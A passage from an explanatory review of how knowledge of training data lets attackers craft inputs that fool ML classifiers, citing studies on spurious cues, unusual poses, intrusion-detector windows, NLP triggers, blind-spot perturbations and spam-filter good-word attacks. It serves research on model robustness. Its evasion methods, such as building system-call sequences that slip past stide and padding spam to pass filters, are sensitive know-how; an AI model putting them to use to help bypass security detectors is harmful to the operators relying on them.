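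Their remedy is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. Standard training minimizes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, while group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. It needs a group label for every training example. Alone, it helped only partly, because a model that fits every training image has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. It worked much better when the team also kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by ending training early. A further version adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, so that training focuses more on small groups.

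| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Standard, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Standard, stopped after one pass | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty, size adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% |

All six models learned from the same images, yet their error on the worst group ranged from 9.5% to 93.3%. An attacker who knew the whole dataset but not the training method could not have told these models apart. The methods in the second and third rows prevent standard training from memorizing the exceptions. With both, accuracy on the worst group falls sharply while average accuracy barely changes, which also fits Feldman's theory.

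The same pattern appeared in CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training images, so no group was small by the usual thresholds. A model trained the standard way still had only 41.1% accuracy on its worst group, compared with 94.8% on average.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analyze a simplified version of this problem that helps explain why more images don't necessarily solve it. A classifier sees two noisy signals, one from the bird and one from the background. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how clear each signal is. The classifier gives the background a weight w relative to the bird, chosen to maximize accuracy on the training distribution. If the two kinds of bird are equally common and equally likely to appear on their usual background, its accuracy is

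½ [1 + erf( (m₁ ± w·m₂) / √(2(m₁ + w²·m₂)) )],

where erf is the error function from statistics. The sign is plus when the background matches the bird and minus when it conflicts. Setting both signals to m = 2, the value Pan and colleagues use in their own calculations, and solving for the best w gives these results:

| Training images with matching background | Accuracy when it matches | Accuracy when it conflicts |
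|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| 75% | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| 95% | 97.3% | 70.9% |
| 99% | 97.7% | 55.8% |
| 100% | 97.7% | 50.0% |

At a 95% match, using the background raises average accuracy on the training distribution from 92.1% to 96.0%, so training favors using it even though accuracy on the rare group falls. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so this error depends on the proportions of the groups, not the number of examples, unlike the problem Feldman describes, which comes from a shortage of examples.

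A gap in the data causes far fewer errors when the true signal is clearer. At a 95% match, making the bird easier to recognize (m₁ = 8 instead of 2) reduces the error on conflicting images from 29.1% to 0.8%. The gap is the same size in both cases, but an attacker gains little from it when m₁ = 8.

This gives the van driver a reason to prefer driving at night to carrying a roof load. Darkness, unlike a roof load, is a cue for "car" in the toll camera's data. It also makes the van's outline harder to see, which lowers m₁.

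### High confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of network can be confident about inputs unlike its training data. A developer therefore can't always rely on a model's uncertainty to flag such inputs for a person to check.

The units of a ReLU network apply the function max(0, t) to their inputs. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For any input x, as the number α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region. The score for class k there is α(v_k · x) + a_k, so the differences between class scores grow linearly with α.

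The network converts its scores f₁, …, f_K into confidences with the softmax function, e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_r). With only two classes, whose scores differ by 0.1α, the confidence in the higher-scoring class is 73% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 100. Hein and colleagues prove that for almost any starting input, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows.

The theorem by Hein and colleagues has two main conditions. The first, which they consider very weak, is that no two classes have the same linear part in any region. The second is that the inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so, as they point out, the theorem does not directly apply to images. It better suits a model that takes raw quantities, such as payment amounts, provided nothing caps them first.

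The theorem shows that developers can't count on confidence falling as inputs move away from the training data. Hein and colleagues add that neither rescaling the scores nor letting the classifier decline to answer would reliably catch such inputs. But the theorem doesn't show that the toll camera will misread a van at night. It is about confidence rather than error, and the class the classifier picks could be the right one. The van also has ordinary pixel values, so it isn't far from the data in the theorem's sense.

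The network's design causes the problem. The same paper proves that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to each training example, give nearly equal confidence to every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class can also prevent arbitrarily high confidence.

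### Face analysis: known errors, unknown training data

Commercial face-analysis products provide some of the best-known evidence of uneven error rates, but outsiders can rarely inspect their training data. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by classifying the people in two public benchmark collections of faces, using a dermatologists' scale of skin types. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one collection, IJB-A, and 86.2% of the other, Adience.

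*Gender Shades* then tested commercial products that classify faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A test set with Adience's mix of skin types could easily hide such a failure. If darker-skinned women made up 7% of the images, a 34.7% error rate among them would add only 2.4 percentage points to the overall error rate.

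A shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data is a plausible explanation for the products' failures, but the benchmarks were not the products' training sets. Other causes, such as cameras that expose dark skin poorly, could produce the same pattern. Even so, an attacker who had looked only at the public benchmarks and assumed that the companies' private data had similar gaps would have picked out the group with the most errors.

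NIST runs much larger tests of face recognition, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person or searches for a person in a database. For its 2019 report on demographic effects, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. It found that most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups, but that the result depended on the algorithm, its application and the data it received. The current edition, *FRTE Demographics*, includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of how error rates vary by age, sex and race for algorithms that compare two photographs. NIST still labels these summary measures as drafts.

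The error that matters most to an impostor is the false match, when an algorithm accepts photographs of two different people as the same person. The Security Industry Association, a trade body with an interest in the technology's reputation, cites one algorithm from NIST's tests in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. Its false match rate was 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and 0.025% for Black men. A large disparity between groups does not guarantee the high error rate an attacker needs. Even at the highest of these rates, only about one in a thousand random impostors would get through.

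Some developers may have nearly closed the gap. In 2022 the company Idemia claimed, based on its own reading of its results in NIST's test, that its false match rates were nearly identical across demographic groups (Biometric Update, *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*).

None of these tests can show how much of the difference comes from the training data. To measure that, researchers need to change the mix of groups in the training set and keep everything else the same.

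### Gaps that cause few errors

The results of such experiments are mixed. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and Recht, 2021) found that the composition of the dataset affected performance most consistently, more so than methods that give underrepresented groups extra weight during training. But *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) found that some groups can be left out of part of the training with no loss of accuracy.

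Alloula and colleagues used chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, online comments and colored images of handwritten digits. They trained a model on a random sample of each dataset, then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. For the X-rays, the model was just as accurate on older patients whether the retraining data included only older patients or none. For the skin lesions, it was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if the retraining data included none from that source.

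Alloula and colleagues checked whether the usual explanations predicted which groups would suffer: that a group had been rare in the first round of training, that the original model had done badly on it, or that its labels were unevenly distributed. None of these was consistently related to how much the group benefited from additional data.

They propose instead that the effect depends on how differently the model represents the groups. Take the embeddings of all examples with the same label and compare those from one group with those from the other. The total variation distance between the two distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. If this distance is at most ε for every label, and two models differ only in a last layer retrained on different mixes of the groups, then the team prove that

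|difference in accuracy on a group| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

If ε is 0.01 and both models are equally accurate overall, changing the mix changes accuracy on either group by at most 2 percentage points. A larger ε allows a larger effect but doesn't guarantee one.

In the digit example, the task was to tell odd numbers from even ones, which depends on a digit's shape but not its color. Removing red or green digits from the retraining data made almost no difference, but removing either the low or the high digits sharply reduced accuracy on the missing ones. The embeddings of low and high digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits.

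There are two reasons to be careful in applying this to attacks. First, the original model had already seen every group, so a share of 0% during retraining was not a true gap. When the team also retrained whole networks and trained others from scratch, the effects were up to ten times stronger, although the distance between groups still predicted them, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.93. Second, the team removed whole groups rather than combinations of a group and a label. A model trained on the toll camera's data without any night images would have no experience of darkness, whereas one trained without only the night-time vans would wrongly learn that vehicles in the dark are cars, which is closer to the situation in Waterbirds.

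Pan and colleagues trained models on 343 different mixes of groups for each of four datasets, including a version of Waterbirds, and found many unbalanced mixes that matched or beat a perfectly balanced one. An attacker therefore can't assume that an unbalanced dataset produces a weak model. But every mix included examples from every group, and the main comparison used accuracy averaged equally over the groups, which can hide poor accuracy on one of them.

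More data can even lower a model's accuracy on its worst group. For one hospital in *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024), adding records from three other hospitals lowered that accuracy from 75% to 50%, probably because the groups were small. The study's other results were erratic, and it found no consistent link between the mix of groups in the training data and the model's accuracy on each group.

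Models can also combine things they have learned separately. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model that has memorized rare examples may use them to handle new combinations. A toll camera that had memorized a few odd-looking vans and a few badly lit cars might handle a badly lit van.

Pretraining on large, varied data may also make up for gaps in a developer's small fine-tuning dataset. Alloula and colleagues tested this with two radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by procedure type or X-ray angle raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 percentage points. An attacker who sees only the fine-tuning data may therefore find demographic gaps that hardly matter, because the pretrained model has already learned to handle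 those patients.

This is limited evidence about pretraining in general, because it comes from two models in one field of medicine. The Waterbirds models also started from pretrained networks, and they still failed on the worst group under standard training.

When the general model is public, an attacker can download it and measure how far apart it places two groups before choosing a gap to try. The attacker would first have to collect examples of the group missing from the dataset. Alloula and colleagues warn that small samples tend to exaggerate the distance, so a few photographs of vans at night could make that gap look more promising than it is.

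## How are inputs built from what the data show?

A van driver can use the gap in the toll camera's data just by waiting until dark. Most gaps take more work to turn into an input, and researchers have done this in four main ways: showing a model a familiar object in an unfamiliar way, joining familiar parts into a new whole, putting a cue where it misleads the model, and moving an ordinary input away from the training data before adding noise. Nearly all of these researchers were testing models rather than attacking them. Some also had the model's outputs or weights, which an attacker with only the data would lack.

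### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

Most photographs of school buses show them upright and at a comfortable distance. Photo collections like ImageNet therefore probably contain very few buses lying on their roofs, although real buses sometimes end up that way.

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how image classifiers handle such poses. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models of objects and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class that matters in traffic, such as school buses, park benches and traffic lights. With a renderer, software that turns a 3D model into a picture, they could place each object at any angle and position.

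The team first checked that the rendered pictures were not unusually hard to classify. They showed 36 common views of each object to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, and it named 83.23% of them correctly, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet's own photographs. When they then chose angles and positions at random, Inception-v3 was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object.

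That figure exaggerates the danger on a real road because it counts every pose equally, however rare. It also includes pictures in which the object is tiny because it is far from the camera, and Inception-v3's correct answers were concentrated among pictures of closer objects. Alcorn and colleagues show many misclassified pictures in which people can easily recognize the object, but they did not limit the 3.09% to such pictures. It may therefore reflect some that people can't recognize either, which aren't adversarial outliers.

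Small changes in pose were often enough to cause an error. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 had recognized, the team changed one pose parameter at a time, such as the forward tilt, and recorded the smallest change that produced a mistake. This was typically about 8 degrees for forward tilt, 9 for sideways roll and 10 for turning left or right.

Alcorn and colleagues used Inception-v3's outputs to learn which poses it misclassified, but an attacker who wants any error hardly needs them, since almost any random pose causes one. Outputs matter more to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. To produce a chosen label, the team described each pose with nine numbers, moved each number slightly up and then slightly down, and measured how the model's confidence in that label changed. They then adjusted the pose in the direction that raised that confidence. Each step takes 18 test pictures,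 so a run of 100 steps takes 1,800. This method produced the chosen label in 92% of runs for the median pair of object and label, compared with 78% for a random search. The team had picked labels that were already common mistakes for that object, so an arbitrary label would probably be harder to produce.

Other models also failed on these poses. AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. AlexNet's result is weak evidence that failures transfer between models, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. YOLOv3, which was trained on a different dataset and locates objects as well as naming them, provides a more informative comparison. On 13 of the objects, it correctly handled 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had recognized but only 24.5%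 of the poses that Inception-v3 had missed.

These failures may occur because the training data lack certain poses. The models may also be fragile even near poses they were trained on, which would fit the errors at 8 degrees. Alcorn and colleagues consider both explanations possible. In support of the first, they cite a test that compared misclassified pictures with their nearest neighbors in ImageNet. They also found that Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

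Training on unusual poses only partly removed the weakness. The team added failing poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data and retrained it. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. So even if a developer has added upside-down pictures of one bus to the training data, an attacker may still fool the model with an upside-down picture of a different bus.

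An attacker can also build inputs with a camera instead of a renderer. Alcorn and colleagues filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and Inception-v3 misclassified frames from all four videos. They also collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced them with their 3D models. Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the reproductions of photographs that were unlike those in ImageNet.

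In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues took a similar approach with real photographs. They collected a large set in which the background, object rotation and viewpoint are random, so a model can't rely on the usual combinations. Existing models performed 40–45% worse on it than on other tests. ObjectNet has no training set of its own, as TechTalks' *Why computer vision algorithms need new benchmarks* (2019) notes. Its designers wanted to expose biases that models had acquired elsewhere, rather than collect pictures that are hard for arbitrary reasons. They did this without detailed knowledge of one developer's dataset, relying on the fact that photograph collections generally lack controls for background, rotation and viewpoint.

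Newer models do much better on ObjectNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an older network that had the same accuracy on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, which presumably show objects in many more settings than ImageNet does. An attacker who judged CLIP by the gaps in ImageNet would therefore expect too many errors.

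Newer models vary in how well they handle unusual viewpoints. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well models pick out objects from viewpoints they had no reference picture for. CLIP and three generations of DINO held up best, while SigLIP2 and TIPS got much worse at extreme viewpoints. Even DINOv3, generally the strongest, was among the worst at extreme views of coat racks and guitar stands. Because this task differs from naming a bus, the results don't show how these models would score on the poses Alcorn and colleagues used. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) cites earlier work that supports the explanation based on gaps in training data. That work found that the robustness of models trained on pictures and text varies significantly with the viewpoints in their training data.

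### The Marines and the detector

Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test with US Marines that is closer to a real attempt at evasion. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, an official at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The agency was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad, and a squad of Marines walked around in front of the sensor for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, Root wanted to see whether any of them could reach the robot and touch it undetected.

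Eight Marines tried to get past the system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Business Insider describes the testers as the Marines who had helped train the robot. They had spent six days producing the training data, so they knew without inspecting it that it consisted of people walking.

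The somersaults best fit the idea of a gap in the training data, since a somersaulting Marine is in plain view and any human guard would notice him. The box and the tree also hid the Marines' bodies, so they might have worked even against a detector trained on much better data. Neither account mentions the Marines seeing the detector's responses while planning.

This account is one official's recollection, not a controlled experiment. It doesn't include a detection rate for Marines who simply walked up on the seventh day. If the detector missed them too, it had a more basic problem than a gap in its data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023.

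### New sequences made of familiar parts

An attacker can also take parts that appear in the training data and combine them into a case that the data do not contain. This works especially well against a system that examines its input in short pieces, because every piece can look normal even when the whole is new.

*Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) analyzed this weakness in stide, a program that watches for intruders on a computer. Running software makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or connect to a network. Stide records the calls a program makes in normal use and stores every sequence of consecutive calls of a fixed length, called the window. Later, it raises an alarm if it sees a sequence that it hasn't stored.

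Suppose the training data are the calls A B D B C and the window is two. Stide stores the pairs AB, BD, DB and BC. An intruder who makes the calls A B C produces only the pairs AB and BC, which are both stored, so stide raises no alarm. With a window of three, stide stores ABD, BDB and DBC, so ABC triggers an alarm.

Tan and Maxion call ABC a minimal foreign sequence because it never occurs in the training data but every shorter run inside it does. It is the sequence equivalent of a maximal uncovered pattern such as vans at night.

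Li and Das (2004), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, state the condition for detection as a theorem. Let m be the length of the shortest minimal foreign sequence in the intruder's calls. Stide with a window of length ω detects the intrusion if and only if

ω ≥ m.

If the window is shorter than m, every run of calls in it also occurs in the training data, because a run that didn't would contain a minimal foreign sequence shorter than m. If the window is at least m long, it can hold the whole sequence, and stide finds a run that isn't in its store. For example, if the training data are a b a and the intruder's calls are a b a b a, the shortest minimal foreign sequence is b a b, so m is 3. Stide misses it with a window of one or two and detects it with a window of three.

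Tan and Maxion confirmed this limit with artificial data. They generated a training sequence of a million symbols, 98% of which repeated the numbers from 1 to 8 in order. The remaining 2% contained rare runs, some of which they joined to make minimal foreign sequences of two to nine symbols. They inserted each one into a long stretch of ordinary data and ran stide with windows of 2 to 15 symbols. Stide missed the inserted sequence whenever the window was shorter than the sequence, which happened in 28 of the 112 combinations of window and sequence length.

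The team derived the sequences from the training data alone, without using stide's alarms to choose them. An attacker would still need to know roughly how long the window is, or make the minimal foreign sequence long enough to exceed any likely window length. The joins are also difficult, because a window that overlaps the start of the inserted sequence contains both ordinary and inserted symbols, and that mixture must also occur in the training data. Tan and Maxion generated new sequences until they found some that fitted, and they describe the process as still something of an art.

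A detector based on a Markov model caught all the sequences that stide missed. The model estimates how likely each symbol is given the ones just before it, so the detector responded to the rare runs inside each new sequence. This suggests that an attacker facing such a detector should build new sequences from common parts instead of rare ones, though Tan and Maxion didn't test that.

Tan and Maxion also found a minimal foreign sequence in records of real intrusions. Earlier researchers had noticed that stide needed a window of at least six to detect every intrusion in a collection from the University of New Mexico, but nobody knew why. Tan and Maxion traced this to a single intrusion record, whose only minimal foreign sequence was six calls long: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. The other records they list all contained a minimal foreign sequence of length two.

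The intruder in that record probably wasn't trying to exploit the window. Tan and Maxion caution that the sequence might have come from a shortage of normal training data instead of the attack. Their preliminary results indicate that an attacker could modify an intrusion so that all its minimal foreign sequences are longer than the window, but *Why 6?* gives no details of such an attack.

The theorem applies exactly because stide only looks up runs in a list. A neural network can take in a long input at once and may handle combinations it has never seen, so the construction is most promising where part of a system still checks its input in short, fixed pieces.

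### Misleading cues

The inputs described so far rely on gaps in the training data. An attacker can instead use a cue that the model learned from the data. For example, if the model associates hedges with stop signs, the attacker can photograph a yield sign in front of a hedge.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a test of this kind, called HANS, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. They suspected that models were using a shortcut, answering that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. This shortcut correctly predicts that "The lawyer laughed" follows from "The judge and the lawyer laughed", but it also wrongly predicts that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge".

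To see whether a model could learn this shortcut from MNLI, a widely used training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, they counted the pairs in which the premise contained every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 supported the shortcut and 261 contradicted it, so it gave the right answer about 89% of the time. As in Waterbirds, there were too many exceptions to call this a gap in the data, but the imbalance could still lead a model to rely on the shortcut.

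The team then wrote sentence templates and filled them in to produce 30,000 pairs. Half of the pairs agreed with the shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it, and the other half contradicted it. They did not use any model's errors to choose the sentences. The team tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then one of the strongest language models. The models did well on pairs that agreed with the shortcuts but generally scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on pairs that contradicted them. This is among the clearest evidence that people can use a model's training data to predict its failures and write inputs that cause them, without first testing the model.

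The prediction is less reliable for any single model. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only random factors such as the order of the examples. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's test questions. On HANS pairs that swap the subject and object of a sentence, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An attacker who knew both the training data and the training method still would not have known which of these versions the developer was using.

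A more aggressive method adds a cue to inputs that the model would otherwise handle correctly. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace et al., 2019) describes a search for short phrases that cause errors when placed in front of almost any text. The search starts with a filler phrase and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement words would push many inputs toward a chosen wrong answer. It keeps the best replacements and repeats. The method needs the weights of the target model or a similar one, so the data alone are not enough.

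On SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, their triggers reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where the hypothesis does follow. A single word, such as "nobody", was enough. An attacker could have found the same word by counting. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues had already ranked words by their pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label in SNLI, and "nobody" was at the top for contradiction. The people who wrote the examples had often produced contradictions by adding a negative word.

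Wallace and colleagues likewise found that their triggers tended to have high PMI with the label they produced. This overlap suggests that counting words in the training data can find candidate triggers with little compute. But counting may not always work as well as a gradient search, which tests how a word affects the model. PMI describes only the training data, and a word with high PMI may not affect the model.

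Triggers can also make a test input invalid. Putting "nobody" in front of a sentence can change its meaning or turn it into nonsense, in which case "contradiction" may not be wrong. HANS avoids this problem because its sentences are grammatical and a careful reader can tell which conclusions follow.

All these language results come from models built between about 2016 and 2019. They show how a model can learn a cue from its training data, but current language models have learned from far more text, so the scores are weak evidence of how often those models would fail on the same sentences.

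### Moving an input before attacking it

Zhang and colleagues introduced the blind-spot attack, which combines knowledge of the training data with the small perturbations used in ordinary adversarial examples. It targets models trained to resist such perturbations.

The usual form of this protection is adversarial training. For each training image x with label y, the algorithm looks for the noise δ that makes the model's loss L as large as possible, subject to a limit ε on how far any pixel may change. It then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the noisy image. In symbols, it tries to solve

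min over θ of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with no pixel changed by more than ε ].

The average covers only the training images, so the algorithm makes the model resistant to noise around those images, but nothing ensures the same resistance around images that differ from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, mostly white on a black background. They changed every pixel value x to

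x′ = αx + β,

where α is slightly less than 1 and β is zero or slightly more. Pixel values run from −0.5 for black to 0.5 for white, so with α = 0.8 and β = 0, black becomes −0.4, a very dark gray, and white becomes 0.4. The digit remains perfectly legible. The team then used a standard gradient attack to find noise that would make the model misread the altered digit.

The usual limit on the noise for this model is 0.3. With α = 0.8, the range from darkest to lightest shrinks from 1 to 0.8, so noise of 0.3 is larger relative to that range. The team therefore also used a stricter limit of 0.3α, or 0.24. The table below includes the resulting background brightness, where 0% is black and 100% is white.

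| α | β | Background | Accuracy before noise | Attack success, limit 0.3 | Attack success, limit 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0% | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5% | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 10% | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 10% | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 15% | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 30% | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

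The model classifies the altered digits as accurately as the originals, so a developer who measured only accuracy would see no problem. But it is much less resistant to noise. With α = 0.8 and β = 0, attack success rises from 9.7% to 94.85%, or to 52.3% under the stricter limit.

At the fixed limit of 0.3, the success rate rises with the brightness of the background and is nearly the same in the two rows that share a background. This suggests that the gray background accounts for much of the success. Someone who tabulated the pixel values in MNIST would see that none of its images has a uniformly gray background.

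Zhang and colleagues measure the average distance to the nearest training examples, which hardly reflects this difference. Even with α = 0.7, the altered digits lie at almost the same distances from the training data as the originals. The team conclude that a defender couldn't reliably detect the attack using this measure. The result also weakens their claim that the altered digits lie in a sparse region, and leaves the attack's success as the main evidence that the digits are in a blind spot.

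The connection between distance and attack success is clearer for unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack succeeded more often against test images that lay farther from the training data. Its overall success rate was 37.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.7% on MNIST and 6.4% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. CIFAR-10 also had the largest measured difference between its training and test images. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about half of its test images are already in blind spots, so an attacker wouldn't need to move them there first.

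On Fashion-MNIST, shifting the brightness with α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 also raised attack success, from 6.4% to 62.6% (55.95% under the stricter limit). The team obtained very similar results against two other defenses that come with mathematical guarantees of robustness, because training can optimize those guarantees only on the training images. All of these defenses date from 2018 or earlier, so the results don't show how well later ones would resist.

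Knowledge of the data helps only with the first step, choosing how to alter the picture. That step alone causes almost no errors, as the accuracy column shows. Zhang and colleagues used the model's gradients to find the noise, so they needed its weights. Someone with only the training data would need a stand-in model to find the noise.

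## How does data access compare with query access?

Research on spam filters comes closest to directly comparing attackers who study data with attackers who query the model. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many harmless words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They measured this first for spammers who got no feedback from the filter and then for spammers who could send it test messages.

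They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled as spam or legitimate. Both filters give each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. They block a message if its weights add up to more than a threshold. A naive Bayes filter calculates each weight separately, from how often the word occurs in each kind of mail. A maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible, and in this test it missed 31% less spam.

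### Spam with and without feedback

Spammers without feedback have to guess which words look legitimate, and Lowd and Meek tried three ways of guessing. The simplest picked words at random from a dictionary. The second used the most common words in one of four public collections of English: Reuters news articles, British writing, British speech, and posts from Usenet discussion groups. The third, called the frequency ratio, ranked words by how much more common they were in one of those collections than in a public archive of spam.

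Spammers who can query the filter have a more reliable method. They start with a legitimate message and replace its words with those of a spam message, a few at a time, until the filter blocks it. The resulting message barely counts as spam, so adding a single good word is usually enough to get it through. The spammers then add dictionary words to this message one at a time and keep those that get it past the filter. A longer version of the search also finds the strongest good words by checking which ones can outweigh an added spam word.

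The table shows how many words the spammer needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in parentheses.

| Method | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | backfires (0) | backfires (0) |
| Common words, best collection | 898 (0) | 845 (0) |
| Frequency ratio, worst collection | 257 (0) | 735 (0) |
| Frequency ratio, best collection | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
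| First good words found by queries | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found by queries | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Adding random words made messages look more like spam to the filters, because spammers already padded their messages with random words and the filters had learned to associate such words with spam.

The frequency ratio worked with 150 words or fewer, but only with the right collection for the filter. Reuters was the best collection against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and Usenet was the reverse, so a spammer without feedback would not know which to use.

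With queries, 30 words or fewer were enough against either filter. Whether the queries are worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to send 10 million, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

These results probably understate what a spammer could do with real data access, because the spammers without feedback never saw the training set. They worked from 1987 news articles and 1992 Usenet posts, while the filters had learned from email sent up to 2004. The attack also exploits cues the filters learned, so it doesn't show how well an attacker could find cases missing from the training data.

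### When the data reveal the model

Lowd and Meek point out that someone with the exact training data and settings of a naive Bayes filter could calculate its exact weights. For this kind of model, data access can be as good as weight access. The filter scores a message by its log-odds of being spam:

ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate)], summed over the words w in the message.

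All of these probabilities come from counts in the training set. Suppose a word occurs in 4% of legitimate messages and 0.04% of spam. Adding it to a message changes the score by ln(0.0004/0.04) = ln(0.01), or about −4.6. Two such words would lower a score of +9 to about −0.2. If the filter blocks messages that score above zero, this one gets through, and the spammer can work that out from the word counts without sending any test messages.

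The settings matter because some words never occur in the training spam. The term for such a word would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Filters avoid this by adding a small constant to every count, so a spammer needs to know the constant to calculate exact weights. The spammer also needs to know the threshold to be sure of getting a message through.

The filters' strongest weights limit how much knowing the exact weights could help a spammer. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that words adding up to −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. The strongest good word had a weight of −0.133 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.635 in the maximum entropy filter. Even a spammer who knew every weight would need at least eight words to reach −1 against naive Bayes and two against maximum entropy. Using words found by queries, it took 29 and nine.

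The maximum entropy filter has no simple counting formula for its weights, but its training has a single best solution for a given dataset and settings, so a spammer who has both can train a copy and get the same weights.

Data access exposes nearest-neighbor classifiers the most, because they have no learned weights and give each input the label of the most similar training example. Anyone with the training set and the similarity measure has the whole model and can find its errors without querying the deployed copy. Stide, an intrusion detector that checks whether short runs of system calls appeared in its training data, is nearly as exposed, because an attacker with that data needs to know only the length of the runs.

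Neural networks usually start from random weights and are trained on the examples in a random order, so two networks trained on the same data end up with different weights. An attacker with the dataset can train a similar network but can't expect to reproduce the target.

### Rehearsing on a stand-in

An attacker with the training data can still use such a network as a stand-in.

An attacker with little data can train a stand-in for the target model by querying it. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to do this for a model that recognizes handwritten digits. The attacker collects ten images of each digit, queries the target for their labels, and trains the stand-in on those labels. The attacker then generates new images that better reveal where the target's labels change, labels them the same way, and repeats the process.

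Attackers don't need to query the target for labels if their examples represent its training data well, according to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on programs that detect malicious PDF files.

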